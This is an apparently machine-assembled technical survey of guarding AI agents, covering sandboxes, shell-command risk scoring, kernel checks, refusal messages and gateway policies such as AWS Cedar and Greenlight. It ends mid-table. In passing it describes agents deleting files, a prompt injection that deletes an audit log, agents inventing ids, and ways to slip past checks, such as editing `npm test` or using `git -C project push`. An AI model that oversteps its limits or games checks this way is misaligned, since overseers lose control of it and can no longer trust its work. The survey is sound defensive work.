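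The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command also deleted or overwrote files. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten of them. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job, as when a deployment script copied the source code and then deleted the original folder. The original files were still safe, because the changes were waiting for the user's approval. But a program played the user, so the experiments don't show whether a person would spot the deletion.

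Claude Code completed 99% of 112 routine file tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced the average number of questions to the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Reading and writing large files was about as fast as on an ordinary file system. The main drawback is therefore that somebody has to do a careful review at the end.

### Analysing a command before it runs

Some of the same damage can be avoided by predicting a command's effects in advance. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, present a checker that examines one shell command at a time without running it. CARE first rewrites the command in a standard form. It then gives it four risk scores between 0 and 1, for what the command does, which files it names, whether it matches a known dangerous pattern, and how it is built. The total is

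```
risk = 0.3 × action + 0.3 × files + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure
```

CARE allows a command if its total is below 0.15 and blocks it if the total is 0.35 or higher. A command with an action score of 0.6 and zero for everything else has a total of 0.18, which is between the two thresholds. CARE blocks such a borderline command if there is strong evidence against it, and otherwise asks a language model to decide.

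On 549 commands, CARE caught 75.91% of the dangerous ones and blocked 0.91% of the harmless ones, taking an average of 2.32 milliseconds. When dangerous commands are rare, more than half of its refusals can be mistakes. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of 10,000 commands are dangerous, CARE stops about 76 of them, misses 24 and blocks about 90 harmless commands.

CARE did worse on 600 commands that a model had written in response to requests for harmful actions. In an isolated test environment, 74.83% of them ran successfully without a guard and 52.50% with CARE. The figure fell to 37.33% when CARE blocked every borderline command instead of using a language model to judge it, but on the first test this version blocked twice as many harmless commands. The model that judged the borderline commands had also written the attacks, which may have made it more lenient towards them.

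A low score therefore doesn't prove that a command is safe, and CARE can't establish the first condition. CARE also considers each command separately, so it can miss harm that accumulates over several steps. Liu and colleagues present it as an addition to sandboxes, not a replacement.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what any command can do, so nobody has to predict each command's effects. The specification can assign the same broad effects to every shell call, such as "may change any file in this folder", and the operating system keeps each call within those limits.

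*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) takes this approach for coding agents. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer want agents to install software and run tests without constant approval, and they argue that lists of allowed or forbidden commands can't make this safe. A study that Rashidi surveys supports their argument. It tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found 69% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the kind of weakness.

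Terok runs the agent in a container, a confined environment that shares the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. It treats the model, any instructions the model picks up and any code it writes as untrusted. It trusts the host, the kernel and the container software, and doesn't cover escapes from the container. This trust is justified only if they are carefully configured and updated. In another benchmark in Rashidi's survey, capable models found and exploited container weaknesses that the researchers had deliberately introduced.

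Vyskočil and colleagues also point out that the agent can reach any secret inside the container, including the key for its own model provider. A shop should likewise keep its payment key outside the container and let a separate program add it to approved requests.

The usual drawback of a sandbox is that it prevents some legitimate work, because tests and builds often need files or connections that it blocks. According to Zhong and colleagues, many coding agents then offer to run the command without the sandbox, and repeated offers lead users to turn it off altogether.

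### Checks in the operating system

If the guard is a software library that runs in the same process as the agent's code, that code can switch the guard off. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) therefore puts the check in the kernel of an experimental operating system, where ordinary programs can't change it. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.) Agents run in a sandbox, and the kernel checks their tool calls before carrying them out.

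To test for complete mediation, Son listed 59 paths by which a program could reach the system. The kernel checks 43 of them, and ten need no check because they only read harmless information or touch no protected resource. The remaining six reach real resources without a check. Son had claimed full coverage in an earlier version of the paper and withdrew the claim after making this list. The builder of any guard can make a similar list, and one unchecked path to the payment service is enough to defeat Rule B.

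Being in the kernel protects the check from tampering but doesn't make its decisions correct. Five of the check's six layers use fixed rules, such as which agents may use which tools. The sixth uses a language model to judge whether the call is dangerous. On 101 tool calls that Son wrote and labelled, the full system caught 30 of 37 dangerous calls and blocked 9 of 64 harmless ones. Without the language model, it caught only 10 dangerous calls. The kernel's protection therefore depends largely on the language model rather than on fixed rules. The model takes about 358 milliseconds per call, and everything else takes about 0.01. If the model isn't available, the kernel blocks every tool call.

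These results don't show which remedy works best, because each comes from a different test. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation and access control on the same benchmark.

### Business rules below the tool call

Lower layers can cover more of the real effects, but they have less of the information that Rules A and B need:

| Where the check runs | What it can observe | What it lacks |
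|---|---|---|
| Shell command | The text of one command | Earlier identifications and the order's payment record |
| File system | Which files a program reads or changes | Whose order is inside a database file |
| Network | Which services a program contacts | The contents of encrypted requests |
| Kernel check on tool calls | The tool's name and arguments | The shop's records, unless somebody supplies them |
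| Payment service | The amount, the card and the request key | Which card the customer originally used for the order |

If Garcia's order and Lee's order are in the same database file, the file system can't enforce Rule A, because it treats reading either order as a permitted read of that file. The payment service can prevent a second refund with the same key, but it will pay the wrong card if the shop's request specifies the wrong card.

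A builder can enforce the main part of Rule A in the shop's database by sending the identified customer's id with every query, so that the database returns only that customer's orders. The id has to come from the program that verified the customer, not from the agent.

For Rule B, the shop would do better to give the agent a narrow refund tool and check its calls against the order's payment record. If the agent also needs a shell, the shop can run the shell in a sandbox that has no payment key and cannot connect to the payment service or the order database. The agent can then make refunds only through the checked tool. A shell command may still ruin a spreadsheet, but staged changes can undo that.

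## Handling blocked actions and measuring the result

When a check blocks Mia Garcia's PayPal refund, the shop has followed Rule B, but she still has no refund. Whether she gets one depends largely on how the runtime responds to the violation.

After blocking an action, the enforcement system can stop the task. This prevents further attempts, which makes sense if the agent has already tried to open several strangers' orders. Stopping is too drastic for an ordinary mistake, because the agent gets no chance to correct it.

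The runtime can also explain the refusal to the model and let it try again. This takes little effort and suits most mistakes, but the runtime needs to limit the number of attempts and keep refusing the call once the agent reaches that limit.

A program can replace a blocked action with a safe one that it chooses. This works well when the alternative is obvious and nobody has to agree to it, as when AgentSpec sets a longer following distance for a car. *SAGE* (2026) describes a similar check that repairs a robot's unworkable steps, such as placing an object in a closed container, before the robot moves. In Garcia's case, the program could satisfy Rule B by replacing PayPal with her credit card, but she hasn't agreed to that.

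Asking a person suits exceptions and unclear rules, but it causes delay and takes up staff time. For Rule B, that person must be a staff member, not Garcia. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, the agent with Agent-C refused her PayPal refund and passed the case to a human.

Of these responses, only undoing the action helps if the violation is found after the call has run. This works for a change to an order's status but often not for a payment.

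A shop would probably combine these responses. It could explain the first refusal, call in a person after the second, and stop the task if it sees signs of an attack.

### Writing the refusal message

The shop could send the agent either of these messages about Garcia's refund:

```
vague:  Action blocked. Try again.

clear:  No refund made. A refund for order #W5490111 can go only to
        credit_card_1 or to a gift card in the customer's account.
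        Offer these options or transfer the customer to a person.
```

The clear message gives the agent enough information to comply by asking Garcia whether she would like the money on her credit card. The vague one doesn't show whether the problem is the order number, the items or the payment method, so the agent may repeat the call, leave out an item, or try another of Garcia's accounts. The check will block each of these attempts.

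A message about a blocked action can include too much detail. If Garcia asks about Lee's order, the message shouldn't reveal Lee's name. A message that repeats Agent-C's formula, "payment must contain gift_card", could lead the agent to invent an identifier containing "gift_card".

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a clear refusal that worked. An airline agent tried to change a booking before identifying the customer. The refusal named the missing step and the documents that would satisfy it, and the agent apologised, asked for them and completed the task. In 28 other runs, the agent received three refusals in a row for the same reason, and only one of those runs succeeded, so repeating a message that has already failed is unlikely to help.

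*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of sending the agent a message separately from the effect of blocking its action. The agent worked in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, where choosing objects in the wrong order can end the task at once. Putting the rule in the prompt hardly changed how often the agent broke it. A message at the moment of the violation raised the average score by 5.65 points but did not prevent every violation. Blocking the action did, and blocking it with a message raised the score most, by 8.63 points.

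A guard needs to both block an action that breaks a rule and tell the agent why. Even an exact message often fails to make the agent comply. When the agent received the broken rule word for word and had two more attempts, it complied in 35% of cases in ScienceWorld and 88% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. LeanGuard's refusals without explanations reduced success on retail tasks.

### Repairing the damage with AIR

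Security teams have a standard procedure for breaches, called incident response: detect the problem, contain it, repair the damage and prevent a repeat. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, apply it to agents. A rule for the shop might look like this:

```
rule @misdirected_refund
trigger return_delivered_order_items
check
  the refund went to a payment method that the policy forbids
remediate
  cancel the payment if it is still pending,
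  then report the order to a member of staff
end
```

After each call to the named tool, the agent inspects the environment and judges whether the condition holds. If it does, the agent carries out the repair, ends the task, and then writes a rule that blocks similar plans in future. Since the conditions are in plain English, AIR is a neural guardrail, and the model that made the mistake also has to recognise it.

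Xiao, Sun and Chen tested AIR with GPT-5 as the agent and judged the outcomes by hand. Their results by category add up as follows:

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | New rule prevented a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 542 | 122 | 535 |
| Controls a household robot | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Uses a web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

The researchers considered 122 of the 567 code incidents repairable. The other 445, almost four in five, involved irreversible actions such as posting a sensitive file online, so undoing actions afterwards is a poor substitute for checking them first.

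Without written repair steps, the agent had to work out the repair itself, and its success rate fell from 92% to 81% for the robot and from 98% to 77% for the browser. The new rules also reduced repeated incidents. Over three rounds of the same 100 code tasks, incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to 0. Because the tasks were the same each time, this is weaker evidence that the rules prevent new kinds of incident.

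AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, although the agent completed only eight of the browser tasks. Safe tasks took 40% to 44% longer with AIR.

### Learning rules from failures with MetaAct

MetaAct also learns from failures but turns them into deterministic checks. A language model reads logs of failed and successful runs and fills in a form. It chooses one of six rule types, such as "do this once before that" or "don't repeat an action that changed nothing", and adds the details and a refusal message. A fixed compiler then turns the form into code.

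Before using a rule, MetaAct replays it over old logs and calculates two shares:

```
coverage     = failed runs in which the rule blocks an action / all failed runs
false blocks = useful actions that the rule blocks / all useful actions
```

An action counts as useful if it changed what the agent observed and came from a run that succeeded or scored well. MetaAct accepts a rule if its coverage is at least 30%, its false blocks are at most 15%, and it blocks at most 10% of the actions in successful runs. Otherwise, the model receives the wrongly blocked actions as counterexamples and tries again, for up to three rounds in total.

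The model needs successful runs as well as failed ones. In an early WebShop experiment, it received only failures, and its rule wrongly blocked 61.4% of the successful runs.

The replay needs no new model calls, because a deterministic rule can be run directly on the logged actions. A shop could test a refund rule the same way on last month's refunds before introducing it. It would need much stricter limits than these, which could allow a rule that blocks one legitimate refund in ten.

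With DeepSeek-V4-flash as the agent, MetaAct's learned rules reduced the share of runs with a violation from 70% to 0% in ScienceWorld and from 40% to 1% in WebShop. Average scores rose by 10.1 and 8.0 points, respectively. When the same lessons were given as text in the prompt instead, 70% and 39% of runs still had a violation. MetaAct found an acceptable rule for only 10 of the 30 ScienceWorld task types.

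### Measures and their formulas

To judge an enforcement system, a builder needs at least these five measures:

```
conformance     = runs that break no rule / all runs
utility         = runs that complete the task and break no rule / all runs
wrongful blocks = permitted calls that the check blocks / permitted calls proposed
added delay     = average time with the check − average time without it
token cost      = average tokens with the check / average tokens without it
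```

Suppose the retail agent completes 80 of 100 conversations, and breaks a rule in 10 of those 80 and in 5 of the other 20. Its conformance is 85% and its utility is 70%. An agent that refuses every request has 100% conformance and 0% utility.

Conformance should be measured per run rather than per action. In ScienceWorld, unguarded agents often ended the task within a step or two by breaking a rule, so they took 220 actions in 20 runs, while guarded agents took 625. A per-action rate would therefore compare short failed runs with longer attempts.

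Papers often leave out wrongful blocks, where the system refuses a call that the policy permits. Kamath and colleagues measured conformance, utility, harm, time and memory for Agent-C, but not how often it did this. Measuring wrongful blocks requires a person to label calls according to the prose policy, because every block is correct when judged by the formula.

Delay is easier to interpret alongside utility. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C made runs 44% longer but raised utility across the retail and airline tasks from about 23% to 48%. Dividing average time by utility gives about 1,000 seconds per compliant completion with Agent-C and 1,450 without it.

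### Scoring with the enforced specification

If the same formulas block calls and score the runs, conformance is 100% whatever the formulas contain. Suppose the agent refunds Garcia's order to Lee's gift card. Agent-C's loose formula for Rule B allows the call, so the scorer counts the run as compliant.

A separate measure of harm can have the same weakness. Kamath and colleagues listed the malicious calls for each adversarial task by hand. But according to their table of metrics, a run counts as harmful only if it also broke the specification, so an action that the specification wrongly permits can't count as harm.

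Zhao and colleagues counted violations with the same guard that had blocked them, so the drop to zero in ScienceWorld was close to guaranteed. When they applied the full set of rules, including a family that their experiment hadn't changed, the guarded runs had 78 apparent violations, all for repeatedly looking around. Excluding these was reasonable, but the difference shows how much a violation count depends on the scorer's rules. The task scores are better evidence because they come from the benchmarks.

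The final state of the environment therefore needs its own test. Someone who hasn't seen the formulas should use the prose policy to write down the expected result, such as one payment of $120 to Garcia's credit card. The test should read the payment provider's ledger directly, because a fault in a database adapter shared with the guard would give both wrong data. Rule A still has to be scored from the trace.

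### No harm in 17 tasks

Kamath and colleagues report no harm with Agent-C in 17 adversarial retail tasks and 17 adversarial airline tasks. If the true rate of harm is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in 17 tasks is (1 − p)^17. The largest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 − p)^17 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/17) ≈ 0.16
```

A system that fails in 16% of such attacks would still pass all 17 tests about once in 20 attempts. A builder would need to run 299 independent tasks without harm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Kamath and colleagues ran each task three times, but repetition adds little evidence because a gap in a rule tends to show up in all three runs or in none. AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks, which by the same calculation is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to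 about 6%.

If the facts and formulas are correct, Agent-C's proof covers every run, including attacks that nobody has thought of, so the 16%, which comes from a sample, is irrelevant to it. A statistical test is useful for failures the proof doesn't cover, such as those caused by stale facts, hidden effects or wrong formulas. But the 17 tasks provide even less evidence about these failures than the calculation suggests, because a harmful run that satisfied the formulas would have been counted as harmless.

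### Does checking cost task success?

In their 2026 survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a "verifier tax", where blocking unsafe actions reduces the share of tasks that agents complete safely. They rate the certainty of this claim as "very low" because it rests on a single study.

That study is *The Verifier Tax*. Sah and colleagues ran two small open models on τ-bench, with and without a verifier that could reject each action. The verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, and after three rejections in a row it let the action through. These are the results for the version whose verifier received the policy rules:

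| Model and domain | Completed, without → with verifier | Completed safely, without → with verifier | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.8× |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 2.6× |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 2.2× |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.0× |

Safe completion didn't fall in any row and was already close to zero without the verifier, so the study doesn't support the claim that enforcement reduced it. Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" to mean the longer conversations and extra computation, which the token counts confirm.

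The survey attributes the low rates to agents that invent customer ids after the verifier blocks the legitimate route, but blocking can't be the main cause, because GPT-OSS-20B completed no task safely without a verifier either. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to identify himself, and the agent searched for "John Doe" with the zip code 12345. The audit may also have been too strict, because it defines a violation to include the use of any identifier that the agent didn't retrieve from the environment. Taken literally, that includes an order number the customer typed.

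Other studies found no loss of performance. Utility rose with Agent-C for all five models, and success didn't fall in the Carnegie Mellon study. But badly fitting rules can make an agent complete far fewer tasks. When Zhao and colleagues ran AgentSpec with rules written by a language model, it completed 34% of the household tasks in the ALFWorld benchmark, while two simple agents without a guard completed 80% and 85%. It completed none of the tasks in WebShop.

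The experiments with LeanGuard and MetaAct show that feedback explains part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because the verifier in Sah and colleagues' study also returned reasons.

The evidence on model strength is mixed. Weak models often can't find a compliant alternative when a check blocks an action, but they also break more rules, so they have more to gain from the check. Agent-C raised retail utility far more for Qwen3-8B than for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *SAGE*, the check raised the share of successful steps by 10.7 points for the simplest planner and had no significant effect on more structured ones. The poor results for GPT-OSS-20B therefore can't be due to its size alone. The simulated customer may have contributed, since Sah and colleagues simulated it with a 7-billion-parameter model and Kamath and colleagues used Claude.

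Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to get stuck. But Soteria's results on long office tasks show that whether checking appears to reduce success can depend on whether a study counts all completed tasks or only those completed within the rules. Dantas and colleagues offer an untested hypothesis that every refusal puts the model in a situation that was rare in its training, and that the resulting errors could grow with the square of the task's length. Sah and colleagues raised the limit on retail conversations from 15 turns to 80, and success rose only from 3.2% to 5.2%, with no gain beyond 30 turns. That experiment changed the number of turns allowed, not the length of the task, so the effect of length is still unclear.

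### Tests for faults that conformance misses

Before launch, the shop can deliberately cause the faults that a conformance score doesn't detect:

- **Stale facts:** Remove Garcia's gift card after the guard has approved a refund to it but before the tool pays. The refund should fail.
- **Hidden effects:** Let the payment service pay but lose its reply, so that the agent tries again. The provider's ledger should contain one payment of $120.
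- **Unchecked routes:** Try to reach the payment service from the agent's shell. The connection should fail.
- **Faulty translation:** Have someone who hasn't seen the formulas write pairs of cases from the prose policy, such as a refund to Garcia's own gift card and one to Lee's. The check should allow one and block the other.
- **Weak tests:** Delete one rule from the specification and run all the tests again. At least one should fail, or the tests don't cover that rule.

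## Deciding whether to build the check into the agent or keep it outside

Besides choosing the rules, the builder has to decide whether the check should run inside the agent or outside it.

An integrated check runs during the model's generation process or in the agent's own software. Agent-C, for example, runs its solver inside the loop that produces each tool call. A separate check runs in an independent component that can refuse an action, so a forbidden action fails even if the agent's software ignores the refusal. A database that returns only the identified customer's orders is one example.

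Some designs make the decision outside the agent but enforce it inside. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a separate gateway that allows a call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The code that intercepts calls and waits for the gateway's answer runs in the agent's own client library, so a program that contacts a tool without this library never reaches the gateway. Yuan and colleagues state that Aegis doesn't defend against this. A builder can test any design by making the agent's process ignore a refusal. If the refused call still goes through, the enforcement is built into the agent.

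A check can use the same logic inside the agent or outside it. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), works in both positions. Jinno (2026), in *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies*, used it in a handler inside the agent's software, while AWS uses it in a gateway between agents and their tools. An SMT solver could also run in either place. Builders can therefore decide whether they need a solver by looking at the rules, and choose where to put the check based on how the agent could go wrong.

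### How the two positions compare

| | Integrated check | Separate check |
|---|---|---|
| What it can see | The conversation, the plan and each token | The finished call, the caller's identity and events from other sources |
| Token probabilities | Available if the builder runs the model | Not available |
| Late refusals | It can reject a call or plan early | The model must write a new call, perhaps after earlier steps have taken effect |
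| Compromised agent | Code in the same process can disable it | It still works if every route to the effect passes through it |
| Reuse | Each framework or model may need its own version | One set of rules covers every agent behind it |
| Trusted code | The check and the agent's software | The check, the gateway and the service that identifies callers |

A check inside or outside the agent can query the shop's database, but a separate system may also have facts that the agent's software lacks. In *OpenKedge* (2026), agents submit proposals to such a system. One of its rules blocks an agent's update if a person changed the same record within the past hour and the agent's trust score is below 0.8. The agent's software would often have no record of that change.

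A rule's trusted code is all the software that has to work correctly for the rule to hold. For an integrated check, this includes the agent framework and every plugin in the same process, since any of them could call the refund tool without the check. A separate check doesn't depend on them, but it does depend on the gateway, the identity service and the network settings that block other routes. Both kinds of check also depend on the program that supplies the facts and on the refund tool itself. Separating the check therefore makes the trusted code easier to keep correct only if the added components are simpler or change less often than the agent's software, which is likely in a shop that updates its agent every week.

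### The case for integration

Building the check into the agent makes the most sense when the main danger is ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. A built-in check can correct the model before it builds further steps on a forbidden call. In the retail tests of Agent-C, deleting and rewriting a call wasted far fewer tokens than resending the whole prompt, and the agent completed more tasks.

A check built into the agent can also prevent a refusal that comes too late. Suppose Mia Garcia wants to exchange a lamp, but only if she can return a chair and have the money sent to PayPal. If the agent exchanges the lamp first and a gateway then refuses the refund, she is left with an exchange she wouldn't have agreed to. The gateway receives two separate calls, and neither shows that the exchange depends on the refund. A check with access to the agent's plan could reject the plan before the lamp is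 exchanged.

The agent's own software also handles every outgoing message, while a gateway in front of the tools does not. If the agent promises Garcia a PayPal refund, the software can hold the message until the ledger contains a matching refund. The software needs a judge model to recognise such a promise, unless it uses fixed text for everything the agent tells customers about refunds.

### The case for separation

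In prompt injection, attackers plant instructions in text that the model reads. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, an agent summarises customer feedback, and an instruction hidden in the feedback leads the model to propose a database command that deletes the audit log. The attacker's text can change what the model proposes, but it can't change a component that the model has no access to. A check built into the agent is also safe from text alone, but code that the agent runs in the same process could change it.

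A separate set of rules is also easier to review than an agent, because a careful reader can go through 30 rules but nobody can list everything a language model might write. AWS says its approach scales only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour.

Rules kept outside the agent can also stay in place when the model is replaced. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security and compliance teams can set rules without modifying the agent's code. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* argues that these controls belong in shared infrastructure because each application team would otherwise implement them differently. But a faulty shared rule affects every agent at once.

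A check kept outside the agent can still be fast. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls, including the trip to a gateway on the same local setup, whereas a model commonly takes one to 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a set that Yuan and colleagues compiled, and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, all of them database queries containing an "or". Because Aegis mainly searches arguments for dangerous patterns, these results are better evidence of how little delay a separate check can add than of how well one enforces business rules.

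### A refund rule at AWS's gateway

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway carries calls from agents to tools. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the gateway intercepts each call and evaluates the rules outside the agent's code. A call goes through only if a rule permits it and no rule forbids it. Brooker (2026), an engineer at AWS, gives a refund rule in Cedar, which in shortened form reads:

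```
permit (refund_agent, process_refund, refund_gateway)
when { input.amount < 500 };
```

Brooker writes that no errant prompt, context or memory can bypass this policy. That is a fair claim as long as every refund goes through the gateway. But the policy doesn't restrict the payment method, so it allows a $120 refund to PayPal. It identifies the agent but not the customer the agent is acting for. It also allows three $499 refunds in a row, because Cedar evaluates each request on its own, as InfoQ (2026) points out.

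AWS therefore added Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions on earlier events. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the gateway's policy engine records each session's events and evaluates these conditions on every request. A shop can use Dogwood to limit total refunds in a session. The limit resets with each new session, so a monthly cap on refunds to one customer belongs in the shop's database.

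One of AWS's examples permits a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent looked up within the past hour:

```
permit transfer_funds
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h get_account_balance::response {
    output.accountId: context.input.toAccount
  }
};
```

This prevents the agent from inventing an account number, but by itself it doesn't stop the agent from looking up a stranger's account and paying into it. A shop could write Rule B similarly, by requiring an earlier order lookup that returned the proposed payment method. But a condition with a one-hour window accepts a result that is 59 minutes old, so the formula can hold after the fraud team has removed the card. The shop could instead give Cedar an entity store, a collection of facts about users and resources, which *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes as commonly used with the language.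 If that store is a copy of the shop's records, it can also be out of date.

### AWS Greenlight

Greenlight, which AWS unveiled in preview at its re:Invent 2026 conference, is the most prominent commercial example of separating the rules from the agent. It helps a company write and check rules, then deploys them outside the agent. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, Greenlight denies access to all tools and network destinations by default, and the company's teams choose which ones to allow. The teams also select source material, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from it.

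Greenlight then uses automated reasoning, which includes SMT solving, to find conflicting rules and paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. After launch, Greenlight can propose updates based on the agent's recent activity, and people must again approve them. This step needs care because the activity may include violations that nobody has noticed, and a proposed rule might permit them.

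The approved rules run in AgentCore Gateway or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. UA.News' *AWS launches Greenlight service for controlling AI agents* reports that an agent in Strands Box cannot see or modify the rules. Such an agent depends on clear refusal messages to learn what it may do.

Before launch, automated reasoning checks every combination of actions in a model of the system. It returns a counterexample if some combination breaks a rule and a proof if none does. During a run, the engine enforces the rules by evaluating the actual calls, using whatever facts it receives.

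ITWeb reports a claim by AWS chief executive Matt Garman that agents with Greenlight "never break their specified rules". Shawn Bice, an AWS vice-president, told Computertrends in *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* that the proof holds only for the policies and the system that the customer has specified and modelled, and that Greenlight is one tool among several. Bice's narrower statement is the one to rely on, because if the model assumes that the refund tool pays once per call, the proof can be correct and Garcia can still receive her money twice after a timeout.

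Garman also argued that an error rate of 0.1% per loop leaves about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 loops. The calculation gives 0.999^1000, or about 37%, if the errors are independent and any one of them makes the task fail. Greenlight wouldn't raise this figure to 100%, because it can block only the errors that break a written rule, and the agent still has to finish the task after a call is blocked.

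The press coverage of the launch cites no independent evaluation of Greenlight, and most of the customers it names, including Delta Air Lines, were planning or considering using the product. AWS points to more than ten years of automated reasoning in services that check who can access its customers' data. That experience is relevant, but those services analyse access settings that AWS itself defines, while a refund rule also depends on a shop's records and tools.

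It is also unclear how much work the rules will take. AWS cited minutes or hours in its announcement, according to Computertrends, but Bice declined to give a general estimate because the legal, finance and other teams may have conflicting requirements. Greenlight can find such conflicts, but people have to resolve them.

A team can do some of the evaluation itself by running AgentCore in `LOG_ONLY` mode, which records what a temporal policy would decide without blocking anything. Someone who knows the prose policy can check those decisions against it before the team switches to `ENFORCE`.

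### The retail refund agent

A sensible default is to give each rule to the lowest layer that can still express it, where "lowest" means closest to the effect. A lower layer covers more routes to that effect and can use more recent facts. For the retail agent, this puts most rules outside the agent:

| Rule | Lowest layer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the user before reading an order (Rule A) | Order database | It returns only the orders of the customer whose id the login program supplies |
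| Refund only to an allowed payment method (Rule B) | Refund tool's transaction | It can lock and read the order and the profile together |
| Accept returns only for delivered orders | Refund tool's transaction | It can read the order's status |
| Pay each return once | Payment service | It can recognise a repeated request key |
| Get an explicit "yes" before a change | Gateway | It can hold the call while a program asks the customer |
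| Do not make up information | Agent's own software | It can insert fixed text about refunds, though the rest depends on the prompt |
| Transfer only requests the agent can't handle | Prompt or judge model | The decision depends on the meaning of the conversation |

Moving Rule A to the database makes the temporal formula unnecessary. Until the customer logs in, the database receives no id and returns no orders, so the steps can't happen in the wrong order.

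The gateway should still test Rule B first, so that it can explain a refusal to the agent.

A generation-level check would add convenience but no protection against forbidden refunds, because the refund tool already refuses them. It could help a small model that often proposes such refunds. The shop should start without the check and add it only if refused calls waste much time or leave many customers without a solution.

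### A coding agent with a shell

A coding agent needs stronger separation because it writes programs whose effects nobody can fully predict. The builder first has to decide what to put in the sandbox. Strands Agents' *The Strands toolkit* describes Strands Box, which runs the whole agent inside a sandbox on a Mac. The Strands software kit can also sandbox only the agent's commands, leaving the agent's process, including its calls to the model, on the host computer. This protects the process from those commands, but a fault in the process can still affect the host. Sandboxing the whole agent is safer when it installs unfamiliar plugins.

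| Rule | Lowest layer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the project's files | Operating system | It controls every file access, whatever the command |
| Contact only approved services | Network gateway | It carries all outgoing connections |
| Never hold a real API key | Network gateway | It replaces the agent's placeholder with the key |
| Publish only tested code | Code server | It can test the exact version it receives |
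| Upload nothing after reading customer data | Sandbox's policy engine | It records both file access and network requests |
| Do not weaken the tests | Human reviewer | The rule depends on what each test is for |

A Strands Box rule for the fourth case shows why a lower layer is better. The rule forbids `git push`, the command that publishes code, unless `npm test` has succeeded within the past hour. An agent could pass the tests, change the code and publish the untested version 20 minutes later. It could also edit the project so that `npm test` does nothing and reports success.

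As printed, the rule also has a gap in its wording because it applies only if "push" is the first argument after `git`. The command `git -C project push` also pushes but has "-C" in that position, so the rule wouldn't forbid it. A code server avoids both this gap and the problem of the old result by running the tests itself on the version it receives. It should take the test files from a place that the agent can't edit.

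A grammar applied during generation can ensure that a command or program is well formed, which avoids some failed attempts, but it adds almost no security. Even if it prevented the model from writing "git push", the agent could run an existing script that contains the command.

### A household robot

A robot needs some checks that are much faster than a language model, and it has no database with the true position of every cup and person. Its rules could go to these layers:

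| Rule | Lowest layer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do not hit a person or grip too hard | Motor controller | It can read distance and force sensors many times a second |
| Stay out of the bedroom at night | Navigation software | It needs only a map, a position and a clock |
| Pour liquid only into approved containers | Check on each action | It needs the identity of the object |
| Turn off the hob before leaving the kitchen | Temporal monitor | It needs the hob's state and the robot's next move |
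| Be considerate towards guests | Prompt | No sensor reading defines it |

The motor controller must work even if the language model crashes, so it should be separate and have its own sensors. But stopping isn't always safe. A robot that stops while holding a pan of boiling water creates another danger, so the controller needs a safe alternative, such as putting the pan down.

A generation-level check adds more here than in the other two cases. If the model runs on the robot, the decoder can limit plans to actions the robot can perform and objects on its map. It can also reject a plan that leads to a forbidden step before the robot picks anything up, when the plan is still easy to change. The motor controller can't do this because it has no access to the plan.

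None of this helps if the robot mistakes a laptop for a tray. Marra and colleagues discuss a related fault in a driving system that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. Since both require the same response, the system may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights and still make the right decisions in ordinary traffic. But an emergency vehicle that is allowed to cross red lights may fail to stop for people if it reuses those concepts. A generation-level check and an action check can both approve the wrong action if they take their symbols from the same faulty vision model.

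### How much a second check adds

Suppose that each of two checks misses 5% of forbidden calls. The chance that both miss the same call is

```
P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)
```

If two checks each miss 5% of violations and their failures are independent, together they miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If both fail because they use the same wrong fact, the second misses everything the first missed, so the combined miss rate stays at 5%.

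Most real pairs fall somewhere between these extremes. Let c be the share of forbidden calls for which a common wrong fact defeats every check, and suppose that the checks fail independently on the rest. Each check then misses a share q = (0.05 − c) / (1 − c) of the remaining calls, and both miss c + (1 − c) × q² of all forbidden calls:

| Share with a common wrong fact (c) | Two checks miss | Three checks miss |
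|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 0.0125% |
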